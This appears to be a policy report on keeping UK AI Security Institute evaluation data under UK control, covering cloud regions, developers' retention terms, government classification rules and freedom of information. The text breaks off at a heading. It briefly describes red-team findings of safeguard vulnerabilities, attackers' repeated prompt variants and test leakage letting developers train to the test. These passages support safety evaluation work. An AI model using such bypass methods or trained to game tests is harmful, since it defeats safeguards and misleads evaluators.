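# Keeping AI safety test data under UK control: data residency, sovereign cloud and legal jurisdiction

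## What AI safety testing is and why the location of its data matters

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or will do when asked. The tester sends the model a set of tasks, collects the answers and scores them. Governments and AI companies run these tests, preferably before the public gets the model, to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or commit fraud. In the UK this is mainly the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside central government. The big developers that let it test their newest models are American or American-owned, so test questions, answers and records often pass through computers that are abroad or run by a foreign company.

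*Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one of the institute's simpler tests, which concerns ordinary crime. AISI worked with other parts of government to write requests for criminal advice. Some were openly harmful, and others were requests an honest person might also make. One asked how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. AISI reworded and repeated the requests to build a large set, put them to a range of models, and had another language model sort each reply into "substantial" help, "unsubstantial" help or refusal. A model that often gives "substantial" help is too willing to help criminals. AISI acknowledges that the test is narrow, because it covers only text, allows no follow-up questions, and measures a model's willingness to help rather than its skill.

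Even so, the test leaves a lot of material behind: the requests and all their rewordings, every answer, the grader's verdicts, and a log of what went to which model. All of this is evaluation data, a term that covers everything a test uses or produces. The grader is a second model that receives the requests and answers, and it may run on somebody else's computers.

Other tests produce longer records. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, and passes if it finds a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The record can include every command the model tried. Human experts also probe models by hand. When AISI wrote the paper, it expected a quick automated round to take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and the most thorough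 testing to take several weeks.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from the AI safety summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, renamed it. He told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In its July 2026 annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) said AISI had tested over 30 advanced models.

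AISI no longer belongs to DSIT. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was splitting DSIT's functions among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In late November, the web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, still placed the institute in DSIT. Most of the documents that govern AISI's work also carry DSIT's name because they are older than the change.

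The UK government has agreements with several AI developers. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the AI Security Institute (AISI) continue joint research into what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The equivalent passage in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser, stating that the work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies that promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier (most advanced) models, under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) announced a partnership on testing dangerous capabilities and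 safeguards.

The three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and they contain no term on where test data should be stored. The Google DeepMind memorandum comes closest, with a clause requiring both sides to follow data privacy law. But privacy law protects information about identifiable people, and a test question about making a nerve agent need not contain any. All three memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, so AISI and the companies may have agreed where data is stored in unpublished contracts.

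Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. They wrote weeks after AISI regained access to new American models, following a 17-day interruption caused by a White House request. In September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

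The AI Security Institute (AISI) does own its test software, Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. It published Inspect as open source in April 2024, so anyone can use and modify it. Inspect handles the repetitive work of sending prompts, holding a conversation over several turns, giving the model tools, and passing answers to a grader. Several other national institutes and independent testers use it, some of them in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A tester can run the same Inspect test on a model in California or one in the next room, so the choice of framework has very little effect on where the data goes. That depends on the underlying computers, including the platform AISI has built for its own tests.

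### Clouds, APIs and weights

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power over a network from a company that owns the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest such companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers. They group their data centres into regions, such as London or northern Virginia, and a customer normally picks the region where a file is stored. For example, the public copy of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is on Amazon storage labelled "eu-west-2", Amazon's code for its London region. The report is public, and the label doesn't show where AISI keeps its test logs, but this is a British government document stored in Britain on an American company's machines.

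This arrangement is common in the UK. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, told MPs in March 2026 that the competition regulator had put Amazon's share of British cloud services at 40 to 50 per cent and Microsoft's at 30 per cent (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Most testing of the newest models goes through an API, an interface through which the tester's software sends questions to a model on someone else's computers and receives the answers. The tester never holds the model. The alternative is to run the model from its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model in their own building, so no question has to leave the building. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or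 grants access to the model.

A British tester could do nearly everything in the UK if open-weight models were as good as closed ones, but they are slightly behind. The AI Security Institute compared the two kinds on cyber tasks in 2026 and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On those figures, a tester who worked only with open-weight models would see a new hacking ability some months after it first appeared in a closed model, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing before release.

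### Residency, localisation, jurisdiction and sovereignty

People who discuss this subject use four similar-sounding terms, and sometimes use one in place of another. To see how they differ, suppose that AISI had saved the log of its crime test in a London data centre run by the British subsidiary of a US company.

Data residency is the physical location where someone stores or processes data. The log's residency is London because the disks that hold it are there. Data localisation is a rule that data must stay in a given country. The log might be in London because of such a rule, or because an engineer chose London from a menu, in which case another engineer could move it to Dublin.

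Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a person, company or thing, and two states can have it at once. British courts have power over the data centre and the subsidiary, while American courts have power over the parent company, which can often give its subsidiary instructions. Onwurah said in the March debate that US legislation lets the American government compel US companies to hand over data even when they keep it in the UK. That power has conditions her short speech left out, but she was right that storing data in the UK does not settle who has jurisdiction over it.

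Data sovereignty is the degree to which one state's law and institutions, and no other's, control the data. The UK has more sovereignty over the London log than it would over the same log in Virginia, but less than it would over one on a machine that the British government owns and runs.

In politics, "sovereignty" has a much looser meaning. Onwurah said the then digital minister, Ian Murray, had told her committee that there was no single internationally recognised definition of digital sovereignty and that DSIT was working on one. A House of Commons Library briefing for the debate defined it in terms of an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. Onwurah objected that, by this definition, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty. Martin Wrigley, another member of the committee, proposed a stricter test, under which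 technology is sovereign if a foreign power could not switch it off.

Wrigley's test is the most useful of these, but it covers only half the problem. Reading data and shutting down a service are different powers, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other. A foreign government might obtain a copy of the London log while the service ran as normal, and AISI might never find out. It might also be able to shut down a service whose files it could not read because AISI had encrypted them and kept the key.

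### Five questions about control

Asking five narrower questions is more practical than using the word "sovereign". The table applies them to the London log and to the closed model that was tested, assuming the model has a US developer and is accessed through an API.

| Question | The log in London | The closed model behind the API |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | London | Wherever the developer keeps its own copy, if it keeps one |
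| Where does the processing happen? | London, if AISI also does its scoring there | On machines the developer owns or rents, possibly abroad |
| Who operates the system? | The subsidiary, perhaps with help from the parent's engineers | The developer, perhaps with a cloud company underneath |
| Which states can compel the operator? | The UK, and the US through the parent | The US, and perhaps other countries where the developer does business |
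| Who can switch the service off? | The cloud company, or a government able to give it orders | The developer, or a government able to give it orders |

Where the data is stored, who owns the cloud company and who controls the model are separate questions, and changing the answer to one often leaves the others unchanged. Moving the log from Virginia to London doesn't affect the cloud company's American parent. Switching to a British cloud company may remove that parent, but the developer can still withdraw the model the next day. A developer based in the UK may also sign agreements through a foreign company. Google DeepMind is based in London, and its British chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the memorandum with DSIT, but the other party named in it is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

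### What is at stake

Testers want to keep their tests secret, partly because some of the material is dangerous in itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds part of its methods from publication because they are sensitive. Working out how a model might contribute to a disaster often requires detailed information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. The test results can be as dangerous as the questions. AISI reports finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, it found more than a dozen in GPT-5 that would have let users work on biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. Until then, anyone who obtained the test log could have used it to get past the model's safeguards.

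Secrecy also helps keep test results accurate. If the people who train a model get the questions, deliberately or by accident, the next version may be trained on them and score well by recalling the answers. AISI also separates the tasks it uses to draw out a model's best performance from the tasks it scores, because using the same ones for both would inflate the result.

Developers also have secrets to protect. An unreleased model is among an AI company's most valuable assets, and anyone who copies its weights has the model. Testers may need more than the model itself; the AI Security Institute has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and safeguard details that were not public. Companies have good reason to ask where this information will be stored and who else could access it, and a British government network may not reassure a firm in San Francisco.

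The remaining interest is the tester's independence. AISI argues that outside testing carries weight because the tester has no stake in the result and chooses which risks to examine. That argument is weaker if the developer can see the questions as they arrive, or can end the test when it dislikes the direction of the results. This is a concern even if no developer has done either, because a public body that checks a company's claims should not have to depend on the restraint of the company or its government.

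These interests conflict. The surest way to protect the questions is to bring the model's weights to the tester, but this is what the developer of a closed model has most reason to refuse. Leaving the model on the developer's machines protects the weights but means sending the questions there. AISI has no legal power to make developers hand over their weights, so it has to negotiate for access.

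## What a test sends to the model's developer, and what is kept

A tester who puts a list of questions to a closed model through an API sends its developer one prompt per question. When the model works as an agent, the tester sends much more, because the model needs the result of each step before it can take the next, and those results come from the tester's own computers.

### One test from start to finish

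In a hypothetical test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) checks whether a model can find a security flaw in a small program and write instructions for exploiting it. AISI's test software, Inspect, runs on a machine in London, and the model runs on its American developer's servers.

Inspect begins by sending a prompt that contains the task, some general instructions and a list of tools the model may use, such as a command line. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the developer's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The reply contains a tool call, a request to run a command, perhaps one that lists the program's files. Inspect runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment on AISI's side. The output exists only there until Inspect adds it and the command to the conversation and sends everything back as a longer prompt. This repeats until the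 model submits its instructions or runs out of turns.

The sandbox stops the model's commands from reaching other systems, but it does not keep the test private. Whatever a command prints goes into the next prompt, so if the model opens the file containing the flaw, the developer receives that file.

Choosing the wrong tool can also put the sandbox itself on the developer's systems. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a command-line tool that runs in the customer's environment and a code execution tool that runs in Anthropic's containers, which can hold data for up to 30 days. The two do similar jobs, so an engineer in a hurry might pick the second by mistake.

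After the model submits its instructions, Inspect sends them to a second model, the grader, along with an expert-written rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain. Inspect then writes the conversation, scores and timings to a log.

| Stage | New data | Who holds a copy | Where it may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task goes out | Task, instructions, list of tools | AISI and the developer | UK, and wherever the developer's servers are |
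| Model replies | Answer, tool call, results of the developer's abuse checks | The developer; AISI gets the answer and tool call | As above |
| Tool runs | Command output, changed files | AISI | UK |
| Longer prompt goes out | The command output, now part of the conversation | AISI and the developer | UK, and wherever the developer's servers are |
| Grader scores the answer | Rubric, verdict | AISI and the grader's provider | UK, and possibly a third country |
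| Inspect writes the log | Full record with scores and timings | AISI, on its own or a cloud company's disks | UK, if AISI chose a UK region |

An API customer can't always tell which country the developer's copy is in. Requests to Google Cloud's "global" address can go to any of its regions, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. If a customer chooses the UK in OpenAI's settings, OpenAI stores their content there but may process it elsewhere.

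### The arithmetic of repeated sending

The prompts get longer because most model APIs can work without memory of earlier requests. Anthropic describes its main API as "stateless", which means the customer sends the full conversation with each request.

Say the test takes 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The first request carries 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Altogether AISI sends

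2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens.

Only 200,000 of the tokens sent are distinct, so the traffic is about 50 times the size of the content. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a test of 200 turns would send 40.2 million tokens to convey 400,000.

Resending the task description with every request gives the developer no new information, but it delays deletion. If the developer deletes each request after 30 days, the last copy of the task remains until 30 days after the final request. If a tester reuses the task over several weeks, each use starts a new 30-day period.

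It is also expensive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a base price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models. At that price, the prompts in this test would cost $101, only $2 of it for new text.

Providers reduce the other $99 by caching. After processing a prompt, the provider keeps the intermediate numbers the model computed from it and reuses them when the next prompt starts with the same text. Axios reported that, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut its charge for text the model had already processed by 75%.

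Ordinary caching reduces computation, but AISI would still send all 10.1 million tokens, and the provider would also hold numbers derived from the test between requests. Anthropic keeps these numbers in memory and deletes them soon after they expire. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Google Cloud has the same 24-hour limit for its Gemini models, but by default it moves some of the cache from memory to disk when memory runs short. Google's customers can switch off the disk storage or the whole cache.

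Reducing the traffic itself requires the provider to keep the conversation. Anthropic is testing a feature called message threads, in which each request carries only the new messages. That would cut the tokens sent in the test from 10.1 million to 200,000. Anthropic would hold the whole conversation in memory for up to an hour after the last use, encrypted with a key that its servers manage. The feature doesn't qualify for Anthropic's zero-retention terms. I think most security officers for a government tester would rather accept the extra traffic, since the developer receives the same 200,000 distinct tokens either way.

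### Which data matters most

The harm from a leak depends on who gets the data. A developer already has its own unreleased model and needs to know about holes in its safeguards so that it can fix them. The unpublished questions are what a tester has most reason to hide from the developer. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would be more interested in other material. The order below is a judgement based mainly on what an outsider could do with the data.

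| Data, most sensitive first | If an outsider gets it | If the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber material | It may help an attacker for years | One more copy for someone to protect |
| Working ways round safeguards | Anyone can misuse the model until the developer fixes the hole | The developer can fix the hole, though perhaps only for the examples it saw |
| Results on unreleased models | Rivals learn what is coming, and attackers learn where it is weak | The developer expects to see many of them |
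| Unpublished test questions | Other developers could train on them | Later scores may no longer measure ability |
| Metadata: times, volumes, accounts, models used | It hints at what the government is worried about | The same |
| Public benchmarks | Almost no harm | Almost no harm |

Biological material is more sensitive than a working method of bypassing safeguards because nobody can withdraw it once it leaks. A developer can patch a model in a week, but a correct answer about growing a pathogen stays correct. Some cyber material goes out of date sooner because software companies fix the flaws it relies on.

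Metadata is among the least sensitive data a test sends, but it is the hardest to keep in the UK. OpenAI's regional storage covers customer content but not what it calls "system data", which includes usage statistics, billing records and, less obviously, the structured output schema, a template of the fields a model has to fill in. Testers often want a grader's verdict in that form, and a field with a name like "identifies_correct_precursor" would reveal part of the rubric. Anthropic caches these templates separately from prompts and warns its healthcare customers to keep patient details out of them. Testers can easily take a similar precaution by giving the fields neutral names.

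The AI Security Institute uses code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release test. These help conceal which company or test a message is about if it reaches someone outside the testing team. They can't hide the account used, the time or the amount of traffic from the company whose model is being tested.

### What the developers keep

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep some API traffic to look for abuse. The default terms for ordinary customers are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, OpenAI's documentation and, for Google's developer API, Google's *Additional usage policies*. Business customers who buy Gemini through Google Cloud have different terms.

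| Provider | Ordinary terms | Zero retention | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days | By agreement | Keeps data for at least 30 days, with some exemptions |
| OpenAI | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | By approval | Zero retention available for GPT-6 Astra, by approval |
| Google, developer API | Keeps prompts, context and answers for 55 days | Possible if the customer avoids certain features | No separate rule in the same policy |
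| Google Cloud | May keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Possible if the customer changes several settings | May log Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) for up to 30 days, in the customer's environment |

These are public terms, and AISI may have negotiated better ones, particularly for models not yet on sale. Anthropic's *API and data retention* page states that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, but its privacy page allows up to 30 days, so a careful tester would plan for 30.

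Under a zero data retention contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response. However, some services that testers would naturally use still store data. Anthropic keeps jobs submitted in bulk for 29 days, because it has to store them to process them. OpenAI's hosted service for running evaluations keeps data until the customer deletes it, even under a zero-retention contract. The law can also require any of these companies to keep data longer, including through court orders that override normal deletion.

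The exception for flagged content is a bigger problem. Automated classifiers scan API traffic for signs of abuse, and many dangerous-capability tests consist of requests that should trigger them. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. According to its privacy page, it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Unless AISI has negotiated an exemption, its most dangerous test material is therefore the most likely to stay on the developer's systems for years. Flags can also interrupt testing. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) warned that developers' enforcement systems could suspend the accounts of researchers running evaluations, and that few developers had adequate appeals processes.

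#### Exceptions for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The requirement now covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and of Claude Mythos, which shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company requires this because some attacks can't be seen in a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a classifier that checks each one separately could miss the pattern. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and the system records each time they do.

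Safety testers such as AISI also routinely reword and repeat their requests, so a system built to detect this sort of attack would probably flag AISI's requests, and someone at the developer might then read the test.

Customers in banking, healthcare and other regulated industries objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic responded with a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts will go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees won't need to read anything. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models, but not on Mythos, for their "own internal business applications". It isn't clear that a British government test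 of weapons knowledge would count as such an application.

OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers after written notice. One ground for withdrawal is to investigate severe risks, and OpenAI staff may then read flagged content. OpenAI has also developed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests. In the zero-retention version, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company sees only the category and severity of each alert.

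Either system would be a real improvement for AISI, because AISI would hold the stored text itself. But OpenAI's alerts would still leave a record. A run of severe biological alerts from a British government account would reveal a lot about what the government was testing that week, even with no prompts attached.

#### Buying the model through a cloud company

AISI could also reach a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, which changes who stores the copy. Anthropic says data retained under its 30-day rule then stays in the cloud company's environment, but Anthropic may still have access to it. For Claude Fable 5, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to choose a setting under which AWS keeps data and shares it with the developer as the developer requires. Google also requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

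Using a model through a cloud provider can mean worse retention terms than using it directly from the developer. By default, Google Cloud keeps logs of every prompt and answer for OpenAI's newer models, including all versions of GPT Astra, for up to 30 days. A customer with zero retention from OpenAI would need separate approval to avoid this. However, Google stores the logs in the region the customer has chosen.

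### Can a developer learn the test?

Researchers have exposed test questions to a developer on a large scale by running their tests. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 academic papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They estimated that researchers had exposed some 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to the models in about a year. This happened largely through the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on users' conversations. The paper doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on any particular item, and these were academics' tests rather than a government's secret ones.

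Developers respond that they don't train on business customers' data. OpenAI has excluded API data from training since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in. Google promises not to train on its cloud customers' data without permission, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. There is good reason to believe them, because a developer that broke its promise would risk its contracts with banks and hospitals to get a better score on one test.

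But the promise is narrower than what a tester needs. An employee who reads flagged questions while investigating abuse learns what AISI asks about, even if no model is trained on them. The company could then write similar questions and train on those without breaking the contract, perhaps to make the model safer. The model would improve more on AISI's test than it did in general.

For this reason the AI Security Institute has argued that evaluators need to protect the integrity of their tests, "for example, through non-logging guarantees". It also wants to agree with companies on how much it will share with them, so that they can trust the results and fix the problems without learning its full method.

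The case against non-logging is that it could make stolen accounts harder to detect. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that it finds this kind of misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A tester's account may give access to a model with its safeguards off, which would make it more attractive to thieves than most accounts. If the developer kept no logs, AISI would have to spot the theft itself. That seems a reasonable job for a government security body, but the developer would be relying on AISI to do it well.

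AISI can't check from outside whether a developer has deleted test data, but it can look for signs of leakage by holding some questions back from that developer. If a later model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard ones from this reserve, the old ones have probably leaked. Each such test uses up some of the reserve, and expert biology questions are slow and expensive to write.

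### The grader is a second way out

Even if a tester negotiates good terms with the developer of the model under test, it may send the same material to another company for marking. The AI Security Institute uses language models to mark open-ended answers against rubrics written by domain experts. The provider of the marking model therefore receives both the tested model's answer and an expert's account of the right one. For a question about a weapon, the rubric, which is never sent to the model under test, may be the most dangerous document in the test.

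If the grader needs the full transcript of the 100-turn test, AISI sends 200,000 tokens in one request. That is small enough to overlook, at about 2% of what AISI sent to the first model, but it contains the entire test conversation.

If the developer's own model also grades the answers, only one company receives the test data, but that company also sees the marking scheme. Grading with a rival's model sends the developer's unreleased answers to a competitor, which the developer is unlikely to accept. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a team that sets up a new organisation for grading has to request it again.

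AISI could avoid all of this by running an open-weight grader on its own machines. Marking against a detailed rubric is usually easier than answering the question, so the grader doesn't have to be as capable as the model it marks. AISI already calibrates its graders against scores from human experts, and it could use the same scores to check whether a local grader is good enough.

Someone first has to notice that the grader is sending data out. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists a way to "manage and audit calls to model providers" as part of the infrastructure evaluators need. A gateway that records every call would include the grader's requests. A list of approved suppliers might not reveal them, particularly if the company that supplies the grader is already approved for another purpose.

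## UK rules on where government test data may be held

British rules determine whether AISI may place a copy of a test with a developer, and the developer's contract determines how long the developer keeps it. The rules are looser than political talk about sovereignty suggests.

The main document is *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* (2025), which the Government Digital Service wrote with DSIT, the trade department, the Government Security Group and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It states that there is "no universal requirement" to keep OFFICIAL data in the UK. Departments may store and process it abroad if their legal, data protection and security arrangements are satisfactory.

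OFFICIAL is the lowest of the government's three classifications and covers most of what civil servants produce. SECRET is for information whose exposure could threaten lives or seriously damage national security or foreign relations. TOP SECRET is for the small amount whose exposure could do exceptional harm. SENSITIVE is a marking within OFFICIAL. Staff must take more care over who sees a marked document, but the marking doesn't change where the document may go. The Ministry of Justice's *Data sovereignty* says marked material follows the same rules as the rest of OFFICIAL.

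The NCSC advises that public cloud, the kind any customer can rent, is "not designed to protect" SECRET or TOP SECRET information. This rules out Amazon's London region as well as its Virginia one. The government routinely holds SECRET material abroad, partly for diplomats and soldiers posted there, so the restriction on SECRET data is about the kind of system rather than its location.

As of January 2026, the web page for *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* listed no revisions. The Government Security Group's *Principle: B3 Data Security*, a policy last updated in May 2025, repeats the OFFICIAL rule and adds that some datasets carry extra risk and that departments should consult their security teams about them. The government has been preparing a new national cloud strategy, but Rackspace's *The UK's Next National Cloud Strategy Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), a cloud company's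 blog post, described its launch in August as delayed.

The guidance covers only public cloud and software that a supplier runs for its customers over the internet. A closed model accessed through an API fits that description fairly well, although the guidance mentions AI only once, in a remark about chips.

### The legal, data protection and security conditions

To meet the legal condition, a department must be satisfied that the supplier is not obliged to share government data in ways incompatible with UK law or policy. This check relies on the NCSC's cloud principle 2.1, which covers where data is physically held and which laws apply there. If the supplier's home country protects data less well than the UK does, the department must decide whether to reject the supplier or use the contract to make up for the weaker protection.

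An American supplier would find this condition hard to meet if it were read strictly, because US law can require the supplier to hand over customers' data. But the same guidance describes such requests as "normal and not specific to Cloud services". Each department has to judge the seriousness of the risk itself, with little help. In March 2026, Ian Murray told an MP that DSIT had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act, the US law at issue, meant for government data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Service Providers* (2026). Contract terms offer limited protection because a supplier can't sign away a duty imposed by its own country's law.

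The security condition applies to all data, not only to information about people as the data protection condition does. It requires departments to protect data from anyone with physical access to the machines, mainly by encrypting what they store (NCSC cloud principle 2.3). For critical systems, departments must also meet the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes an organisation must achieve. The framework's data security principle, B3, also covers information that would help an attacker, such as network designs, so AISI would need to protect the plans of its test platform as well as the tests.

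A department can follow these rules only if it knows where its data is. The Ministry of Justice tells staff to ask where a system is, who operates it and who owns it, and to ask about backups and remote access from abroad. It treats the location of processing as the combination of all the answers, and warns that a Microsoft data centre in the UK may have administrators in Brazil or New Zealand. On that view, a test log stored in London is processed partly in the US if an engineer in Seattle can open it.

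### What trade agreements allow

The guidance says departments should not demand UK hosting by habit, partly because the UK has signed trade agreements that prevent "unjustified data localisation". A department may still require it for a justifiable reason, such as speed for users in the UK. If someone believes only UK hosting can deal with a security risk, the guidance refers them to the Government Security Group.

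These trade commitments only weakly constrain AISI. The UK joined the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, in 2024. The pact's electronic commerce chapter prevents governments from forcing businesses to use local computers, but it excludes government procurement and information held by or for a government. AISI can therefore keep its own test logs in Britain without breaching that chapter.

Preferring British-owned suppliers is harder. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement binds both the UK and the US. For the contracts it covers, a government may not treat a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. The agreement exempts purchases that national security requires. AISI could probably make a case for using this exemption for weapons-related tests, but a department buying ordinary office software would struggle to.

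### Personal data in test logs

The UK GDPR, the country's main privacy law, restricts transfers of personal data to separate organisations abroad. Test logs can hold more personal data than their subject suggests, such as a researcher's username, the name of the expert who wrote a marking scheme, or details of a real, rather than invented, person whom the model mentions while drafting a fraudulent email.

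The simplest lawful way to send the data abroad is to choose a country whose protections the government has approved. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the standard for approval from "essentially equivalent" protection, the older European standard, to protection "not materially lower" than the UK's. If the country has not been approved, the sender can use a standard contract, but must first conclude, acting reasonably and proportionately, that the data will be protected to the same standard.

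The UK has approved transfers of personal data only to some American organisations. The UK-US data bridge, in force since October 2023, covers those that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a scheme of privacy commitments, and signed up to its UK extension. Before relying on the bridge, AISI would have to check that the developer's entry on the US government's public list includes the extension. AISI would also have to label some data, such as genetic data, as sensitive, because the framework doesn't automatically treat it that way. If the developer isn't on the list, AISI would need the contract and a risk assessment.

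According to Murray's answer, the government examined the CLOUD Act when it approved the data bridge, because it had to consider American officials' access to personal data. It has therefore studied the risk to personal data, such as a researcher's email address, in more detail than the risk to test data, such as a question about nerve agents.

Privacy law is rarely a good reason to keep a test in the UK, because AISI can usually remove the personal details before sending it abroad. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets organisations disregard the rules on transferring personal data abroad where national security requires it.

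### Freedom of information

Developers who share secrets with AISI also have to consider freedom of information requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, and the authority normally has 20 working days to release it or refuse with reasons. The Act applies to AISI because AISI is part of a government department. The Act also covers information that someone else holds for the authority, so a log moved to Virginia could still be requested.

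AISI would have several grounds for refusing:

| Exemption | What it could protect | Must AISI weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 41, information given in confidence | A developer's account of its safeguards | No, though a public-interest defence can defeat the claim of confidence |
| Section 43, trade secrets and commercial interests | AISI's own scores for an unreleased model | Yes |
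| Section 24, national security | Weapons-related questions and answers | Yes |
| Section 22A, research in progress | Results that AISI intends to publish | Yes |

Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act gives developers the strongest protection, but it covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else. AISI's own test scores don't fit easily, though they may be what would embarrass the developer most. To withhold them, AISI would have to argue that releasing them would harm the developer's business and that this harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, can overrule AISI. A clause that labels everything confidential may help AISI's argument, but the Act would still apply to the information.

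Developers guard such material closely. Liam Byrne chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In his letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a report by METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic had declined to provide it because the redacted passages could speed up rival developers' work if made public. Byrne replied that the company could share them with the committee in confidence, which is also how AISI obtains much of what it knows.

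### Three test files

Suppose AISI holds three files. One is a log of an open-weight model answering a public benchmark. AISI would treat it as OFFICIAL with no marking and could store it in any region that met the three conditions, preferably after removing the researchers' usernames. AISI would have little reason to refuse a request for the log, except perhaps to publish its own analysis first.

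The second is an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report on an unreleased American model, including a working way round its safeguards. Under the general rule this file could also go to Virginia, but the Government Security Group recommends specialist advice for datasets of this kind, and the developer's contract may well be stricter than government policy. Moving the report to a London cloud region would solve only part of the problem, because a foreign intelligence service could still target it there. DSIT's *Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which invites suppliers to help improve public-sector computing, says that public cloud "struggles to defend against the most capable adversaries".

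The third file is a SECRET set of weapons-related questions. AISI can't put it in public cloud in any country, so it needs a separate system approved for SECRET. AISI also can't send the questions to a closed model through an ordinary commercial API, because the developer would then be processing SECRET information on unsuitable machines. It could test an open-weight model on its own secure system, persuade a developer to put a closed model on a secure system, or write less sensitive questions that test similar skills.

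Staff classify a question before the test, but they don't know how dangerous the answer is until the model has given it. A capable model might respond to an OFFICIAL question with material that a weapons expert would mark SECRET. The developer would already have processed that answer, and AISI might have saved it in public cloud. AISI can reduce this risk by first trying new questions on a model inside its secure system, but a stronger model may still give a more dangerous answer.

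### British cloud companies and the 2025 guidance

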